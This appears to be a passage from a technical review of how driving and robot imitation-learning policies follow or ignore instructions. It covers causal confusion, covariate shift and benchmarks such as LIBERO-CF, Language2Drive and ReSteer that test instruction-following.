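Wang and colleagues wanted a car that followed commands without branches. Their network adds a latent variable $z$, a list of 64 numbers that represents other influences on the driver. During training, a helper network infers $z$ from the image, the command and the recorded action. On the road, the car samples $z$ from a distribution that depends only on its observations, and the action module combines it with the command.

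In this design, the helper network receives the driver's action as input, so $z$ could come to encode the turn and make the command redundant during training. Wang and colleagues took no special precautions against this and found that the car still followed commands reliably. It reached 88% of destinations in the training town and 71% in the new one, better than the branched car with its hand-written rules. So a car can follow commands without a switch, at least when there are only four.

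To make the car safer, they then taught it when to disregard a command. Their method, command augmentation, distinguishes the command someone issues from the command the car should carry out. They copied each moment of ordinary lane driving and changed the issued command in the copies to a turn, but kept "stay in lane" as the command to carry out. At junctions, they changed the issued command from a turn to "stay in lane" but kept the turn as the command to carry out.

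The lane-driving copies pair the same image with every possible command and always the same action, so ignoring the command there doesn't increase the model's error, here by design. With 10% of commands wrong, the augmented car reached 83% and 65% of its destinations, while none of the other four models exceeded 19%. The commands it learns to ignore are ones it couldn't feasibly follow, such as a turn into a wall, so this isn't ignoring instructions in the sense used so far.

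Kishky, Eraqi and Elsayed (2024), in *End-to-end Steering for Autonomous Vehicles via Conditional Imitation Co-learning*, kept the branches and dealt with the shortage of data in each. Their network adds to each branch's output a weighted share of the others' outputs. For a left turn the result is

$$A_{\text{left}} = \hat A_{\text{left}} + w_1 \hat A_{\text{right}} + w_2 \hat A_{\text{straight}} + w_3 \hat A_{\text{follow}}$$

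where $\hat A$ is what a branch produces on its own, and the network chooses weights between −1 and 1 to suit the scene. The left-turn output can thus draw on what the right-turn branch has learned.

They tested the cars on routes with a single turn. The ordinary branched car succeeded 94.7% of the time in the training town under familiar weather. In a new town, it succeeded 52.5% of the time in familiar weather and 46.3% in new weather, and co-learning raised these figures to 81.3% and 75%. The branched car's main weakness here was evidently unfamiliar surroundings. But sharing removes some of the switch's protection, because if all the weights approached 1, the four outputs would become nearly the same sum and the command would hardly matter.

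### How driving systems take instructions now

Codevilla himself later worked on a car without the switch. Xiao, Codevilla and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving with Multi-View Attention Learning*, reported no "obvious differences" between switching branches and feeding in the command, and chose the latter because it was simpler to train. Their network adds the command and speed to the image features before a transformer, which relates different parts of the scene to one another. In busy traffic it completed 88% of routes, compared with 72% to 76% when the command and speed joined after the transformer. The late position is closer to the 2017 command-input design, so part of that network's trouble may have been that the command arrived too late to influence how it processed the image. The comparison can't settle this, because the speed moved along with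 the command and many failures in traffic are collisions. (Speed can mislead a network too, as in the inertia problem, where a stopped car stays stopped.)

Short commands remain common. The planner in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) turns each command into a learned list of numbers and adds it to a similar list for the speed, while *DriveWorld-VLA* (2026) puts the words "turn left" in a prompt. But some commands are derived from the car's recorded path rather than from someone giving directions. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) describes the usual practice for nuScenes, a popular collection of real driving recordings, where the command is "turn left" if the car moves more than two metres to the left within the next three seconds. A bend in the road can be enough to produce that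 label, and in that case the command can be inferred from the image.

Other systems receive points on a map. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) trained the same network with either commands or target points, which lie in the middle of the lane about 30 metres apart. With commands, the car completed 56% of its route on average and strayed from it 0.86 times per kilometre. With target points, it completed 84% and never strayed. Much of the benefit came from the points showing where the lane was, since a car that steers towards the nearest point also corrects its drift. However, when the next point lay beyond a bend, the car sometimes cut the corner into the opposite lane, a smaller version of what the car with the arrow had done in 2017.

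Systems on real roads can receive much richer directions. *EponaX* (2026), from Horizon Robotics, encodes the route ahead, upcoming manoeuvres, recommended lanes and the speed limit. These take up nine of the 1,163 positions in the network's input at each time step, and images fill nearly all the rest. Over about 240 kilometres in Shanghai, drivers intervened for safety reasons three to five times per 100 kilometres. That count presumably leaves out turns the car missed safely.

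Driving VLAs accept whole sentences, but they don't follow them reliably. Hu, Wang and colleagues (*Latent-Centroid Steering*, 2026) call this the command-following gap and attribute it to regression training, which they argue draws the network towards the most common trajectory for a given view. Regression can't be the whole explanation, since the best prediction from an image and a command still depends on the command wherever the command affects the driver's action. In *doPlan* (2026), replacing a passenger's instruction with a counterfactual one moved the path planned by the Alpamayo 2.0 model by an average of only 0.22 metres over five seconds. Turning up a setting that amplifies the instruction raised this to 0.68 metres.

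Martinez-Sanchez and Greer (2026), in *Instructions Before Actions*, tested four driving VLAs on recordings from 117 real intersections. They froze each recording shortly before the stop line and asked for each legal manoeuvre that the driver hadn't made. (*Language2Drive* (2026) makes a similar comparison with cars that keep driving in simulation.) Given a sentence together with a command from a fixed list, Qwen-Drive planned the requested manoeuvre in 78% of cases at 15 metres from the line and 89% at 5 metres. With the sentence alone, it did so in 43% and 34%. The same network can follow a command from a list but often fail to follow a sentence that asks for the same manoeuvre.

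For another of the models, Alpamayo 2 Super, the distance to the junction mattered more. After further training on drives with spoken navigation prompts, it planned the requested manoeuvre in 55% of cases at 15 metres, 25% at 5 metres and 4% at the stop line. By the time the car reached the line, its recent movement may already have shown which way the driver was going. When Martinez-Sanchez and Greer altered the input so that the car seemed to be parked at the line, the figure rose from 4% to 34%. They changed both the earlier images and the record of the car's motion, so it's unclear from this test which of the two had been overriding the instruction.

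## Is ignoring instructions a case of causal confusion?

Causal confusion occurs when an imitator relies on something that accompanied the expert's action instead of what caused it. The robot that did whichever task it associated with its camera viewpoint seems to be an example. In its training data, the viewpoint accompanied the operator's movements, but the request caused them. Researchers developed the idea and several remedies mostly using policies that received no instructions, so how much applies to instruction-conditioned policies is an open question.

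### The brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both reproduce the recorded actions closely, but only the second drives well. The first learned to brake when the light is on, but the light comes on only after braking, so the network never starts to brake.

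Their causal graph shows how an effect of braking can predict braking. The state at time $t$ consists of factors $X_1^t, \dots, X_n^t$, such as a pedestrian's position or the brake light. Factors that the expert responds to have an arrow to the expert's action $A^t$, and the rest are nuisance variables. The previous state and action, $Z^t = [X^{t-1}, A^{t-1}]$, have arrows to every factor of the current state, including the nuisance variables. A driver who braked a moment ago has switched the light on, and the pedestrian who made the driver brake is usually still in the road, so the light and the braking are correlated in the recordings.

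Once the network drives, its own actions replace the expert's in $Z^t$. A pedestrian in the road is still a reason to brake, but the light now reflects only what the network has just done. To cope with this change, the network has to learn $p(A^t \mid do(X^t))$, which describes what the expert would do if someone set the factors by hand. For example, switching the light on by hand would not make a human driver brake.

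An extra input can therefore lower the prediction error and make the driving worse. De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the state in five tasks: MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock its way up a hill, Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and three Atari games. In the Atari games, a small number on the screen showed the previous action. All the networks reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. The networks that didn't see the previous action approached the expert's scores as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that did see it needed many more demonstrations or never reached that level. In Pong, the network with the extra input predicted the expert's actions better but played worse.

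"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" cites another group's driving results that show the same pattern. A network that also received the car's past positions had a lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on held-out driving than one that didn't (0.834 against 0.989). But when driving, it averaged more collisions (6.49 against 3.38) and more interventions (2.94 against 1.30), although these counts varied widely.

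### Searching for the true causes

If each of $n$ factors may or may not be a cause, there are $2^n$ candidate graphs. De Haan and colleagues train one network to cover them all. A list $G$ of zeros and ones says which factors the policy may use:

$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi([X \odot G,\; G])$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so a zero in $G$ hides the corresponding factor. The network also receives $G$ as an input. Training draws $G$ at random each time, so the network learns a policy for every candidate graph.

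The computer then finds the right graph through one of two kinds of intervention. With expert queries, it runs a mixture of the candidate policies, finds the states where they disagree most (for example, an empty road with the brake light on), and asks the expert what to do there. It scores each graph by how well its policy matches the expert's answers. With rollouts, it runs one candidate policy for a whole episode and scores its graph by the total reward. In both cases, it uses a linear regression on the scores to estimate how much each factor helps, so it doesn't have to try every graph.

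On MountainCar and Hopper, rollouts identified the true causes within tens of episodes. Querying the expert also worked there, and took far fewer queries than DAgger, a standard method that retrains a learner on expert labels for the states it reaches. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. On the three Atari games, querying the expert failed, but rollouts closed the gap in two.

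The method needs inputs that separate the factors. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three inputs, the reward after 20 expert queries was −165, compared with −140 when the inputs were separate. For images, they first had to train another network to separate the factors.

Recordings alone could not replace the interventions. In MountainCar, the previous action carried 0.654 bits of information about the current one, and the two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707. Given the previous state and action, all three figures fell below 0.03 bits, so a standard causal discovery test would have identified none of them as a cause. The test fails for any factor that the past fully determines. De Haan and colleagues mention in a footnote that a constant goal is such a factor. An instruction that stays the same throughout a task is a constant goal, so the test would not detect its effect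 on the expert.

### Stopped cars and copycats

The brake light is a made-up example, and in the experiments the researchers added the misleading input themselves. The inertia problem arose unintentionally, in a car that took turn commands. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) gave the network the car's speed along with the image and the command. In the recordings, a car that is stationary, for example at a red light, nearly always stays stationary for the next moment. The network learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, so the car stopped too often and had trouble starting again.

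More data could make this worse. In an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather and no traffic, the share of drives that ran out of time rose from 4% after 10 hours of training data to 42% after 100 hours. (In the same town with familiar weather it fell from 13% to 8%, so the effect wasn't universal.)

The car needs its speed to decide whether to accelerate or brake, so Codevilla and colleagues could not remove that input. Instead, they trained the image-processing part of the network to also predict the speed, so that it would pick up visual signs of how fast the car should be going. With 10 hours of data, this raised the success rate in that setting from 66% to 90%, but in regular traffic only from 54% to 56%. They call speed prediction "not a final solution".

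A copycat policy repeats its previous action. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) expect such policies wherever the expert's actions change slowly and recent observations reveal the previous action. For example, if a driver waits at a red light and then sets off, a policy that always repeats the last action is wrong only when the light changes.

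They trained imitators on six simulated robots, using two successive observations of the joint positions. To detect copying, they measured how well the previous nine actions predicted the next one. On Hopper, the squared error was 0.0086 for the expert's actions and 0.0011 for the imitator's. The imitators' actions were more predictable than the expert's on all six robots.

Their remedy adds an adversary, a second network trained to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features, and trains the policy to prevent this. Consecutive actions are similar, so removing all information about the previous action would also remove much of what the policy needs to predict the current one. The adversary therefore also receives the correct current action, so the policy can make the adversary less accurate only by discarding information about the previous action that the current action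 doesn't already provide. A further penalty limits how much information the features carry.

| Average reward | Plain imitation | Graph search with 100 interactions | Adversary and penalty | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 293 | 145 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Walker2d | 592 | 474 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | 820 | 714 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Reacher | −64 | −68 | −54 | −10 |

On Hopper, the adversary without the penalty raised the error on held-out expert actions about tenfold, but the reward rose from 293 to 683. Wen and colleagues report no significant improvement so far on tasks with camera images.

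VLAs show a related failure when given an instruction. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), models learned to pack a fast-food order from demonstrations that always began with two burgers on the table. The operator packed one first, so a single burger left on the table became the cue for the next step. When the test began with only one burger and the same instruction, the models failed to track which steps were complete.

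### Confusion or covariate shift?

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) disputes the causal diagnosis. In de Haan's experiments, the imitator sees everything the expert responds to, so no hidden factor influences both the state and the expert's action. The expert would therefore act the same way whether a state occurred on its own or someone created it: $p(A \mid X) = p(A \mid do(X))$. Given unlimited recordings that cover every state, ordinary imitation would find the right policy.

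One explanation for an imitator's errors is limited data, or a network that can't represent the expert's policy, made worse by feedback. A car that brakes by mistake receives "braking" as its previous action a moment later, and brakes again. It ends up in situations that were rare in training. This is covariate shift, a change between training and use in how often a model receives each input. If the imitator errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step under training conditions, its expected number of errors over $T$ steps can grow as $T^2\epsilon$. If an expert labels the states the imitator reaches, the bound is $T\epsilon$. With one error per thousand steps and a task of 100 steps, the bounds are 10 errors and 0.1 errors.

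Spencer and colleagues also repeated some of the experiments with different networks and more thorough training. Adding the previous action did no harm on MountainCar, where the average reward rose from −107.8 to −105.4, compared with −99.6 for the expert. On Walker2d the average reward fell from 5,349 to 4,451, but it varied so much between runs that the drop is only weak evidence of harm.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. De Haan and colleagues also describe the failure as an effect of distributional shift, and Spencer and colleagues accept that imitators come to rely on inputs that merely predict the action. Both would expect the confused car to brake if someone painted a glowing light onto its camera image, so that test can't distinguish their views. They disagree about what a policy can learn from recordings.

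If Spencer and colleagues are right, more recordings should reduce the failure, provided they cover the situations the imitator will meet. Giving more weight to the situations the imitator gets into should also help, and Spencer and colleagues propose using a simulator to identify them. More recordings wouldn't fix a failure due to a hidden cause. As they concede, if a driver brakes at the sound of a horn and the network receives only images, even unlimited recordings won't supply the missing information.

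Ten times the data made the inertia problem worse in one setting, but all 100 hours came from a single town, and Codevilla and colleagues blame the lack of variety. The coverage condition wasn't met, so this result isn't evidence against claims that depend on it.

The objection is strong for brake lights and copycats, because some frames contradict the shortcut. These frames are rare, but they occur each time a driver starts to brake, when the light is still off, and each time a driver sets off, when the previous action was to wait. A scene that always comes with the same instruction has no such frames, so the data can't distinguish a policy that follows the instruction from one that ignores it. Reweighting can't help either, because it needs at least some recordings with a different instruction. If 1% of the recordings at the first table came with a request for the bowl, and users later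 asked for the mug and the bowl equally often, each bowl recording would count 50 times.

Feedback also can't explain a failure that occurs before the policy has acted. If an experimenter swaps the instruction while the arm is still at rest, the experimenter has changed the input, not the policy's actions. This is still covariate shift in the broad sense, because the combination of scene and instruction is new.

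Halfway through a movement, the situation is closer to the brake light example. The arm's position results from its earlier actions, and in training that position was always consistent with the instruction. This would explain why π0 and π0.5 followed a switched instruction when the switch came at the very start, but almost never when it came 15 steps later.

### When the missing cause is the instruction

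Ignoring an instruction is therefore a case of causal confusion. The operator reached for the mug because someone asked for it, but the deaf policy reaches for it because of what is on the table. In the other cases, the policy relies on a proxy for a cause that the designers may not have identified, such as whatever made the driver stop. Here the proxy replaces the instruction, which the designers know and can set at will.

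This makes interventions much easier. Nobody has to search through $2^n$ graphs to discover that the instruction should matter. Changing the instruction also leaves the rest of the input untouched, whereas a car's speed is hard to change without changing the situation. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) consider it impractical to set observations directly, so they intervene only on an episode's initial state. An instruction can be changed at any moment, and an operator at the first table can fetch the bowl when asked. That one demonstration contradicts the shortcut, and counterfactual training data is based on this idea.

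However, expert queries and rollouts don't help if the instructions stay paired with their usual scenes. A policy that ignores its instructions still earns the full reward in those scenes, and an expert labelling the states it reaches would confirm every action, so DAgger would collect more data without correcting the policy. Both methods become useful again once someone varies the instruction given in a scene.

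Hiding the proxy works only if the policy doesn't need it to do the task. If the two tables differ only in their tablecloths, then with the cloth hidden, only the instruction indicates whether the user wants the mug or the bowl. But an open drawer may reveal that the task is to close it, and the arm needs to see the drawer to do that. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, their method never hides an observation that influences the expert, so it would rightly leave the drawer visible.

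Choosing the right inputs isn't enough either. The correct graph for the table includes the mug, the bowl and the instruction, since the expert responds to all three. A policy given all three can still fetch the mug every time because it combines them wrongly, and a list of permitted inputs doesn't specify how to combine them.

### Do the remedies carry over?

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) claim in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* that each instance of causal confusion has needed its own fix, and that nobody has shown any of these fixes to work on another instance. They make an exception for querying an expert online, which is general but expensive. Their instances include robots that act on the camera viewpoint and ignore the instruction.

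They add their own example, in which a small network learns from an operator's takeovers to correct the actions of a frozen robot policy. They prove that if the small network receives the frozen policy's action as an input, learning the correction is equivalent to learning the operator's whole action from scratch. In a simulated task of placing a thermal pad, the frozen policy succeeded 57.5% of the time. Corrections raised this to 95%, but success fell to 40% when the small network also received the policy's action. They fix this by withholding that input, much like covering the dashboard. They say the harm arises because a small network can't learn the whole action from a few takeovers, so their case also fits Spencer's diagnosis of limited data and limited networks.

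Wen's results support the claim. Graph search had worked when de Haan and colleagues added the previous action as a separate input, but it did worse than plain imitation on all four robots where Wen and colleagues could run it. They suspect that graph search failed to separate the factors. Dropout, which randomly hides past observations during training, had helped in de Haan's MountainCar and Hopper experiments, but did worse than plain imitation on five of Wen's six robots.

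Gaze data count against the strict version. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where human players and drivers looked, and trained networks to concentrate on the same parts of the image. Across 15 Atari games with the previous action shown on screen, this improved scores by an average of 27.1% over plain imitation. It also gave gains of 13.0% in the unaltered games and 8.2% to 8.5% in simulated driving, so the same method helped both with a planted distraction and in ordinary scenes. The researchers say, however, that it isn't designed for copycat behaviour, where the misleading information lies in the sequence of observations.

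*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) built a new form of graph search into a transformer policy for robots, which outperformed the same kind of policy without it.

None of these experiments tested a remedy on a policy that ignored its instruction, so the claim still stands for that case. Gaze data is unlikely to help when the scene alone reveals the task. An operator who always fetches the mug at the first table also always looks at it, so a policy that ignores the instruction matches the gaze data as well as one that follows it. Training the image-processing part to predict gaze before it receives the instruction could even strengthen the policy's reliance on the scene.

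Of these remedies, intervention depends least on which proxy the policy has learned. It involves creating situations where the proxy and the true cause disagree, and recording what the expert does. In Wen's experiments, DAgger scored 2,170 on Walker2d with 1,000 queries, close to the expert's 2,428 and well above the adversary's 1,296. For a driving policy, researchers can ask an expert what to do in dangerous situations that the policy has caused. For an instruction-conditioned policy, they need to give a different instruction in the same scene and record a demonstration of the new task.

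## How can one tell whether a robot or car is following its instruction?

The most direct way to check whether a machine follows instructions is to give it a different instruction in a familiar scene, which can also produce the training data it lacks. Researchers use three other tests: they train a policy without instructions, remove the instruction from a trained policy's input, or change the instruction while the machine is moving. A policy can pass one of these tests and fail another because the tests measure different things.

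### Training a policy without instructions

The earlier comparison from *LangForce* is a test of this kind. On the 24 household tasks of the RoboCasa simulator, a policy trained from images alone succeeded 44.6% of the time, and one trained with language 47.8%. Both handle objects poorly and fail more than half the time, but the ratio of their success rates still gives an estimate of how often the image-only policy attempts the right task. If the two handle objects equally well and the policy with language always attempts the right task, the image-only policy must do so about 93% of the time (44.6 divided by 47.8).

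The same experiment on LIBERO gave very different results for one of the four suites:

| LIBERO suite | Success with language | Success without language |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The experiment shows whether a benchmark requires language. Of these four suites, only Goal clearly does, because its ten tasks share one scene. On Object, a policy that has never received an instruction scores 99.6%, so a score of 98.8% isn't evidence that a policy follows instructions.

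Testing a policy trained without language can't show whether a policy trained with language uses its instructions, because the two are different networks. The policy with language may well use its instructions even where it could manage without them. In *LangForce*, for example, a policy trained without language on the robot datasets BridgeDataV2 and Fractal had almost no success in SimplerEnv, a simulator with four tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate. *LangForce* calls this the key evidence that policies take a visual shortcut. But the same kind of network, trained on the same recordings with language, succeeded 55.2% of the time. If it had learned to ignore its instructions, it should have failed too.

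The instructions may have helped that network learn and then become unnecessary. To check this, one would have to remove the instruction from the trained policy's input.

### Deleting the instruction

Fang and colleagues removed the instructions in the LIBERO tests described earlier. Averaged over the four suites, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 69.1% of trials without an instruction, π0.5 in 51.7% and π0 in 18.5%. With their usual instructions, all three succeeded in 94% to 97% of trials.

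A policy that still has a high success rate without an instruction can get the task from the scene. A large drop is harder to interpret, because the policy may need the instruction, or the empty instruction may disrupt the network because it is unfamiliar. On the Object suite, π0 scored only 26.8% without an instruction, but the policy in *LangForce* that trained without language scored 99.6%, so a lack of information in the scene can't explain π0's failures.

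π0 also shows why a drop doesn't prove understanding. It lost more than the other two when the instruction disappeared, which might suggest that it depended on the meaning of the words. But when Fang and colleagues gave it a different instruction instead of none, it completed the scene's original task far more often than the one they had asked for (45.0% of trials against 9.6%).

Recording where the arm goes helps, because success rates may not show which object a policy was reaching for. Fang and colleagues mapped where π0.5 closed its gripper in 50 trials. With the usual instruction, the grasps clustered tightly around the object it had learned to pick up in that scene. With no instruction, most grasps were still centred on that object, so removing the instruction had affected the movement more than the choice of target.

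Success without an instruction doesn't prove that a policy ignores instructions either. The GR00T policy acted on an empty instruction but could still follow a different one. Users mostly want to know what a policy does when they ask for a different task.

### Asking for something else in the same scene

Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF to test whether policies follow their instructions. The benchmark has 50 tasks that keep LIBERO's scene layouts but change the instructions. Some new instructions name an object that was only part of the background in training. Others name a different object from the usual one, describe a longer task with new targets, or name an object the policy never encountered in its LIBERO training. Each policy attempts each task 50 times.

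The benchmark's grounding rate is the share of trials in which the gripper touches the object named in the instruction, whether or not the robot then completes the task. Its success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completes the task. Fang and colleagues also calculate both rates for the task that the scene was paired with in training, and call those rates "biased". The table gives averages over the four groups of tasks.

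| Policy | Touches the requested object | Completes the requested task | Touches the trained object | Completes the trained task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |

A gripper can touch both objects in one trial, so the two touching rates add up to more than 100% for some groups of tasks.

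The biased rates make the failures easier to interpret. A low success rate alone could mean that π0.5 froze or knocked things over, but in 60.9% of trials it completed the task it had learned for the scene instead of the one it was instructed to do.

Averages can also hide large differences between kinds of task. On the longer tasks, a fourth policy, X-VLA, completed the requested task in 47.6% of trials and the task it was trained on in only 9.1%. When the instruction named a different object in a familiar scene, it never completed the requested task and completed the trained one in 50.2% of trials. Testing only one kind of task could therefore have suggested either that X-VLA follows its instructions or that it ignores them.

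A new instruction can also change how a movement begins without changing how it ends. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on a real arm with 20 demonstrations of moving a cup and pouring Coke into it, and one demonstration each for Sprite and Fanta. When they asked for Sprite or Fanta, the arm often poured Coke. It made mistakes like this more often when it had to pour than when it only had to pick up a can. In another scene, the arm had learned to put an apple on a tray and then a banana. When told to place only the apple, it often added the banana too, so an experimenter who checked only the first object it touched would have recorded a success.

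### Requiring both answers

A policy that ignores its instruction still passes a test whenever the instruction matches what it would have done anyway. *Language2Drive*, a driving benchmark from October 2026, guards against this by testing instructions in pairs. A simulated car starts twice from the same situation, with the same map, traffic, recent history and random seed. It is told to turn left in one run and to go straight on in the other. Both instructions are feasible, but no single drive can satisfy both.

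Software checks each drive against a precise criterion, such as which exit the car took. To succeed, a drive must meet the criterion for its own instruction, fail the criterion for the opposite one, and satisfy further conditions on safety, progress and timing. Let $s_0$ and $s_1$ be 1 if the car succeeds on the first and second instruction, and 0 otherwise. The two scores are

$$\text{individual success} = 100\left\langle \frac{s_0+s_1}{2} \right\rangle \qquad \text{paired success} = 100\,\langle s_0 s_1 \rangle$$

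where the angle brackets denote an average over all pairs.

Suppose a car that always turns left is tested at junctions where the first instruction is to turn left and the second is to go straight. It succeeds on the first and fails on the second, so $s_0 = 1$ and $s_1 = 0$ at every junction. Its individual success is 50 and its paired success is 0. A car that follows both instructions scores 100 on both measures.

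A car that ignores its instructions and chooses at random between left and straight on will sometimes choose correctly in both runs, which counts as a paired success. If it chooses left with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25%. Using the same random seed in both runs should prevent this, because the car would make the same choice twice. However, software that runs several processes at once doesn't always reproduce its random choices. A paired score of a few percent is therefore weak evidence that a car follows instructions.

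The main test uses 64 situations in the CARLA simulator. Each has a pair of opposite instructions, and each instruction is worded three ways, so each driving system makes 384 runs. The instructions include turning at a junction, passing or staying behind a slow truck, parking in a named bay, and visiting two bays in a given order. LMDrive succeeded in 12.24% of its runs, the highest rate of the six main systems, but never followed both instructions in a pair. Alpamayo 1.5 and SimLingo each did so for two of 192 pairs, and the other three systems for none. Across all six, in 93.2% of successful runs, the system failed when given the opposite instruction.

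This percentage depends heavily on how rarely the cars succeed. Even if success on one instruction were unrelated to success on the other, about 91% of successes would have no matching success on the other instruction, given each system's own success rate. One therefore can't tell from the 93.2% whether a car ignores its instructions or just seldom succeeds in carrying them out.

LMDrive's consistency is better evidence of a fixed preference. It completed 14 instructions under all three wordings. It never completed both instructions in a pair, so it must have failed the opposite of each of those 14 under all three wordings too. Unrelated successes and failures would rarely produce this pattern. But the opposite instructions may have been harder in those situations.

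The results also depend on how strict the criteria are. *Language2Drive* includes looser criteria that, for example, accept a car near the right parking bay even if it doesn't stop there. SimLingo met these in 48.70% of runs and in both runs of 35.94% of pairs, so when it met them under one instruction, it usually also met them under the opposite one. But the same way of driving can sometimes meet the looser criteria for both instructions. The strict criteria rule this out, but they also fail a car that chose correctly and parked badly.

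### Changing the instruction halfway

The tests described so far fix the instruction before the machine moves. In *ReSteer*, Chen and colleagues changed it partway through a task to measure steerability, which is how reliably a policy switches to the new task. They used LIBERO's Goal suite, where all ten tasks are possible in the same scene. In each run, the robot started one task, and then the instruction changed to one of the other nine. They tested switch times at five-step intervals over the first 100 control steps and ran each combination of tasks and switch time ten times, for about 18,000 runs per policy. The steerability score is the share of runs in which the robot completed the new task.

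When the instruction changed during the movement, OpenVLA-OFT scored 0.25, MolmoAct 0.30 and π0.5 0.40. All three succeed more than 90% of the time on the same tasks when the instruction stays the same. The policies mostly followed changes made early in the movement but failed more often on later ones, so the average overstates how well they respond late in the movement.

These scores are consistent with the result of training without instructions. The Goal suite requires language, so any policy that scores above 90% on it must be using its instruction. But a policy can need its instruction at the start and stop responding to it once the arm's position reveals the task.

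The result of a test can depend heavily on when the instruction changes. OpenVLA-OFT models followed 97% of instructions swapped at the start of a run in a scene used for ten training tasks, but completed only about a quarter of the tasks requested midway through a run.

Chen and colleagues also tested when a policy's visual features begin to indicate which task the robot is doing. They trained a linear classifier on those features to tell apart two runs that began in the same scene under different instructions. The classifier could not separate the runs before the robot had grasped anything, but it was almost always right after the grasp. This shows that the features then contain information about the task, but not that the policy relies on it.

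### Estimating the effect of the instruction without running the task

Measuring steerability takes thousands of runs, so Chen and colleagues looked for a measure that takes less work. They estimate the conditional mutual information $I(A;C \mid O=o)$ in a single state $o$, using the trained policy's actions instead of the expert's.

The experimenters keep the state fixed, give the policy every instruction, and draw 32 samples of its planned movement for each. The estimate is the entropy of all the samples pooled, minus the average entropy for a single instruction. To calculate these entropies, they place a smooth bump around each sample and add the bumps to get a probability density.

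Suppose a robot arm rests between a mug and a bowl, and requests for the two are equally common. If the policy goes to the requested object 90% of the time, the instruction carries 0.53 bits of information about the policy's choice. If it goes to the mug 90% of the time when asked for the mug and 70% of the time when asked for the bowl, the instruction carries only 0.05 bits. The second policy responds only weakly to the instruction and usually goes to the mug even when asked for the bowl.

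The estimate's correlation with the steerability score was 0.74 across several policies and above 0.9 for different versions of π0.5. Chen and colleagues generate extra training data in states where the estimate is low.

A policy can have a high estimate and still disobey its instructions. If an arm always fetches the bowl when asked for the mug, and the mug when asked for the bowl, the instruction carries a full bit of information about which object the arm will fetch, yet every request fails. Chen and colleagues point out that different instructions can also lead a policy to make different wrong movements.

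They argue that a low estimate is more conclusive. For two equally likely instructions $c_1$ and $c_2$, the information, measured in nats rather than bits, is at least half the squared total variation distance between the policy's two action distributions, which measures how much they differ. If following a new instruction requires the distributions to differ by at least $\varepsilon$, then a state with less than $\varepsilon^2/2$ of information can't be steerable.

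This proof assumes that the two instructions call for different actions in that state, which isn't always true. The Goal suite includes one task of putting the bowl on the plate and another of putting it on the stove. While the arm is still reaching for the bowl, the same movement is right for both, so even a policy that follows either instruction perfectly would have an information estimate close to zero. The instructions must call for different movements before a low estimate is a sign that the policy is ignoring them.

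### Ruling out a lack of skill

A failed counterfactual instruction is still hard to interpret, mainly because the policy may have lacked the skill to carry it out. Each of the four studies handles this problem differently.

*LangForce* reports tests of deliberately simple tasks on a real arm. An ordinary VLA learned to pick and place four vegetables from 100 demonstrations of each, all in the same scene, and succeeded in 71 of 120 trials. The equal practice makes it less likely that the failures came from a lack of skill with one particular vegetable. But the published figures give only successes, so they don't distinguish picking the wrong vegetable from dropping the right one.

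Fang and colleagues use the grounding rate for this purpose, since touching an object takes less skill than completing a task with it. When they removed the familiar object in their earlier experiment, the three policies touched the requested object in 64.4% of trials on average, up from 39.0%. The policies could therefore reach it in many of the cases where they had gone to the familiar object instead. Some of the remaining failures may come from poor recognition or from heading to a remembered location.

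Their most convincing evidence comes from a test with three identical white cups in front of a real arm. π0.5 had learned from 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle cup and one each for the left and right cups. When asked for the left or right cup, it took the middle one in 15 of 20 trials, picking it up successfully each time. Because the cups were identical, the arm could clearly grasp any of them, but π0.5 may not have learned what "left" and "right" referred to from a single demonstration each. With cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta, though, one demonstration each for Sprite and Fanta was enough to get the arm to the requested can in 19 of 20 trials.

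*Language2Drive* uses a driver program with access to information that the tested systems don't have. For each of 30 pairs of instructions set in reconstructions of real roads, this program completed both instructions three times. This shows that the tasks were possible, but not that the tested systems had the skill to complete them.

A more useful check is to compare the paths a car takes under opposite instructions. If the car responds to instructions, these paths should differ even if it drives clumsily. On the reconstructed roads, Alpamayo 1.5 never crashed or left the road, and it covered 97% of the intended routes on average. But its paths under opposite instructions were typically only 0.15 metres apart. Under pairs of instructions for different speeds, its speeds typically differed by 0.21 km/h. Some of these pairs require only a small change, such as about 20 versus about 22 km/h,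 but 0.21 km/h is small even compared with that. Poor driving is unlikely to explain such similar behaviour.

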